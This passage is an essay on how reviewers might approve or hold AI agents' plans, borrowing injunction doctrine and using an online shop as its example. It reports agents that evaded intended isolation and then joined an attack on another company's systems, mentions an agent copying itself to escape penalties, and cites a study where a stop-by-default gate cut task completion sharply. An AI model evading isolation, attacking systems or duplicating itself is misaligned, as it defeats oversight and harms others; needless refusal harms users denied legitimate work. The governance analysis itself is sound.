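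A reviewer can reduce the problem by letting people object. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a model for governing AI agents in which people can object to what an agent does and receive compensation if they turn out to be harmed. But someone who never heard about the plan can't object to it. Perez uses the term "epistemic standing" for the general issue of whose knowledge counts in a decision to stop a system.

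The shop could easily email the spoon maker a day before canceling her contract, and she would probably point out that the contract has six months left. The shop can't consult 50,000 customers about every plan, but it could ask them once, when they order, whether it may share their records. Asking helps with harms that somebody has thought of, but the six questions don't help with any others.

### After the plan has run

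Bray notes that a judge needs less justification to change a preliminary injunction than a permanent one. But once the shop's agent has sent out the purchase records, the reviewer can't change anything that matters. Plan review therefore seems to need a stricter test than the courts use.

The contrast is real but easy to overstate. Approving a plan is like refusing an injunction, since both let someone act. If a judge refuses to stop the brother from demolishing his mother's house, changing the ruling after the demolition won't bring the house back. Holding a plan is like granting an injunction, since either can be lifted when the reviewer or judge learns more. Both can therefore usually correct a mistaken stop much more easily than a mistaken go-ahead.

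The reviewer can also approve a plan in stages, which judges rarely do. The agent could reprice 50 items tonight, and a person could look at the sales in the morning before the agent changed the other 1,950. If the agent has confused two price lists, a few dozen customers will have overpaid instead of 1,500. Staging doesn't work for the purchase records, because sending even one customer's record discloses it permanently.

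### When a price becomes permission

If a test allows harm that can be compensated, companies might conclude that they may cause any harm they can pay for. The shop could overcharge people on purpose, knowing that it will have to refund only those who complain. Even if it repaid everyone, it would have used their money without their consent. Goodin objected to governments using future compensation to justify harm, and Nozick asked why people should be free to harm others and pay afterwards.

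Some designs come close to inviting this. In *Resourced Authority*, a company whose agent stays within its authorized limits risks no more than the bond it has posted. That encourages companies to join the system, but it gives them no financial reason to care about harm from authorized acts beyond what the bond covers.

The best reply is to limit the test's role. The reviewer should apply it after checking that the plan is lawful and that the agent has authority for it. Passing the test then means only that the harm doesn't need special attention for being irreparable, not that the harm is excused. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* similarly distinguishes compensating for a failure from showing that the failure cannot happen.

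It also helps to ask whether the shop would still want the plan if the harm did not occur. It would still want to change its prices if nobody overpaid by mistake. If the plan makes money only because customers overpay, the harm is the point of the plan, and the shop's ability to refund them shouldn't count in its favor. This question won't catch a company that becomes careless because it knows it can pay, so someone also has to track how often mistakes happen.

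### Many copies of one agent

Judges usually deal with one defendant at a time, but thousands of businesses can run the same agent. Suppose 5,000 shops use this one, and an update makes every copy confuse the two price lists. If each shop's customers lose $6,000, the total is $30 million. Each shop could perhaps pay its own share, but suppose they all told their reviewers that the agent's vendor would pay from a $2 million reserve. Each reviewer would reasonably mark a $6,000 harm as compensable, but the reserve would cover only about 7% of the customers' total losses.

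LawAI, a research institute that works on law and AI, describes a harm as practically compensable if the liable party can pay for it without going bankrupt. A party that can pay for a harm once may go bankrupt if it has to pay for the same harm 5,000 times. Bindschaedler and colleagues found this problem on a smaller scale in a simulation, where a bond ten times the largest single payout covered up to eight failures at once but fell short at sixteen.

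Reviewers also cannot assume that copies fail independently. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a test in which the company had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Perez recounts that about 700 then took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

One possible answer is a separate fund for each agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that AI agents could need registered capital or insurance, an idea it takes from the Roman *peculium*, a fund that capped a slave owner's liability for what the slave did. It also warns that an agent facing a penalty might copy itself and obtain new credentials. Separate funds therefore work only if somebody controls how many agents there are.

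A reviewer at one shop can't see all the plans that depend on the same reserve, so the vendor or an insurer, who can, has to add up the possible claims and stop promising the money once it is fully committed. The vendor can also send an update to 50 shops before sending it to 5,000.

### A 1% chance of a $1 billion loss

Since *Winter*, American judges have required plaintiffs to show that irreparable harm is likely. A reviewer who copied that rule would make a bad mistake with rare disasters. Suppose a plan would save its owner $200,000 but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss that nobody could compensate. The plan would pass because a 1% chance isn't likely, even though the expected loss is $10 million, fifty times the benefit. Under the same rule, the reviewer would hold a plan that would probably cause an uncompensable loss of $5,000.

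The mistake gets worse with repetition. A judge may see only a few cases like this in a career, while a reviewer may approve hundreds of plans in a week. If she approves 100 plans that each carry an independent 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%, even if she was right each time that harm was unlikely. With 300 such plans, it is about 95%.

Later lawsuits would not make up for a lenient review. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once a harm is large enough, making it larger no longer affects the company's finances. LawAI acknowledges that even punitive damages after smaller accidents work poorly against risks that come without warning.

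The reviewer should therefore drop the word "likely" and record the size and the chance of each irreparable harm separately. This is closer to the draft *Restatement* on remedies, a summary of the law by legal scholars. Bray quotes it as referring to "the nature, magnitude, and likelihood of any harm". The error-cost formula from injunction law also combines the size of a harm with a probability, but its probability is the plaintiff's chance of winning, not the chance that the harm occurs.

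However, the courts' worry about far-fetched disasters also applies to reviewers. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.001% chance, and forecasters that miss many ordinary dangers will not give a trustworthy figure for a rare one. At 0.001%, the expected loss in the example is only $10,000, and the plan looks worth carrying out.

So the reviewer needs something better than a bare number before she stops a plan. She could ask for a specific account of how the disaster would happen, with evidence for each step, much as the judges did when the gas pipelines' argument depended on five things all going wrong. If each step is plausible and the loss would be enormous, she should hold the plan even though nobody can show the loss is likely. If the account depends on a step with no evidence, she can reasonably let the plan go ahead. In cases between these, she will have to use her judgment,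 and she will sometimes be wrong.

### Who has to do the persuading?

A court lets the defendant keep acting unless the plaintiff persuades the judge to stop him, because the defendant may turn out to be in the right. An AI agent has no comparable claim to be left alone. Its owner has an interest in getting the work done, but can often wait until morning. A reviewer can therefore reverse the court's rule and hold a plan until someone shows that its harms can be compensated or are worth the risk.

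The reversed rule changes the result when nobody knows whether money could repair the harm. If the spoon maker asked a judge for an injunction and couldn't show that the lost income would close her workshop, she would probably lose. Under the reversed rule, the agent would have to show that she could survive the delay before it could carry out its plan. Waghmare and Sufi treat unknown tools in much the same way.

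An agent that stops by default is rarely unsafe, but it gets little done. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately reversed the forecasts that an agent's gate relied on, the agent's safety score rose to 90, but its task completion score fell from 82 to 14. Bray similarly warns judges against a "zero-tolerance mindset" toward harm before trial.

How the developer implements the default also makes a big difference. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) tested a check that pauses an agent and tells the user what is missing when the agent lacks information, can't confirm a fact, or doesn't have approval for a binding step. They ran seven models through simulated personnel and server work, with 120 hazardous requests that an agent should not carry out as given and 24 that it should. With only written instructions to be careful, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 permitted tasks.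 With separate software enforcing the check, it completed 22, and the system stopped 108 of the 120 hazardous requests.

The models are older and there were only 24 permitted tasks, so the exact rates don't mean much. Across the seven models, the check still let through 9% to 13% of the hazardous requests, and up to a quarter of the permitted tasks went unfinished. But the results suggest that a strict default can be usable if the agent has to name the specific thing it lacks. The six questions would also identify what is missing, so the shop's agent could be told "add automatic refunds", which is more useful than "too risky".

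The default should depend on the harms a step could cause. If every harm gets six clear answers and the sums are small, the agent can go ahead without waiting for a person. If a harm is irreparable, or nobody knows whether it is, the step should wait for a person, ideally with a deadline to prevent long delays.

Waiting can also cause irreparable harm. Suppose the shop's agent discovers on a Friday night that a heater the shop sold can catch fire, and proposes to email all 900 buyers at once. A mistaken warning would hurt the manufacturer's reputation, which money might not repair, so a reviewer who considered only the plan would hold it until Monday. The reviewer has to ask the same six questions about the delay, because a heater could catch fire on Sunday and kill someone, and money could not compensate the family for that death.
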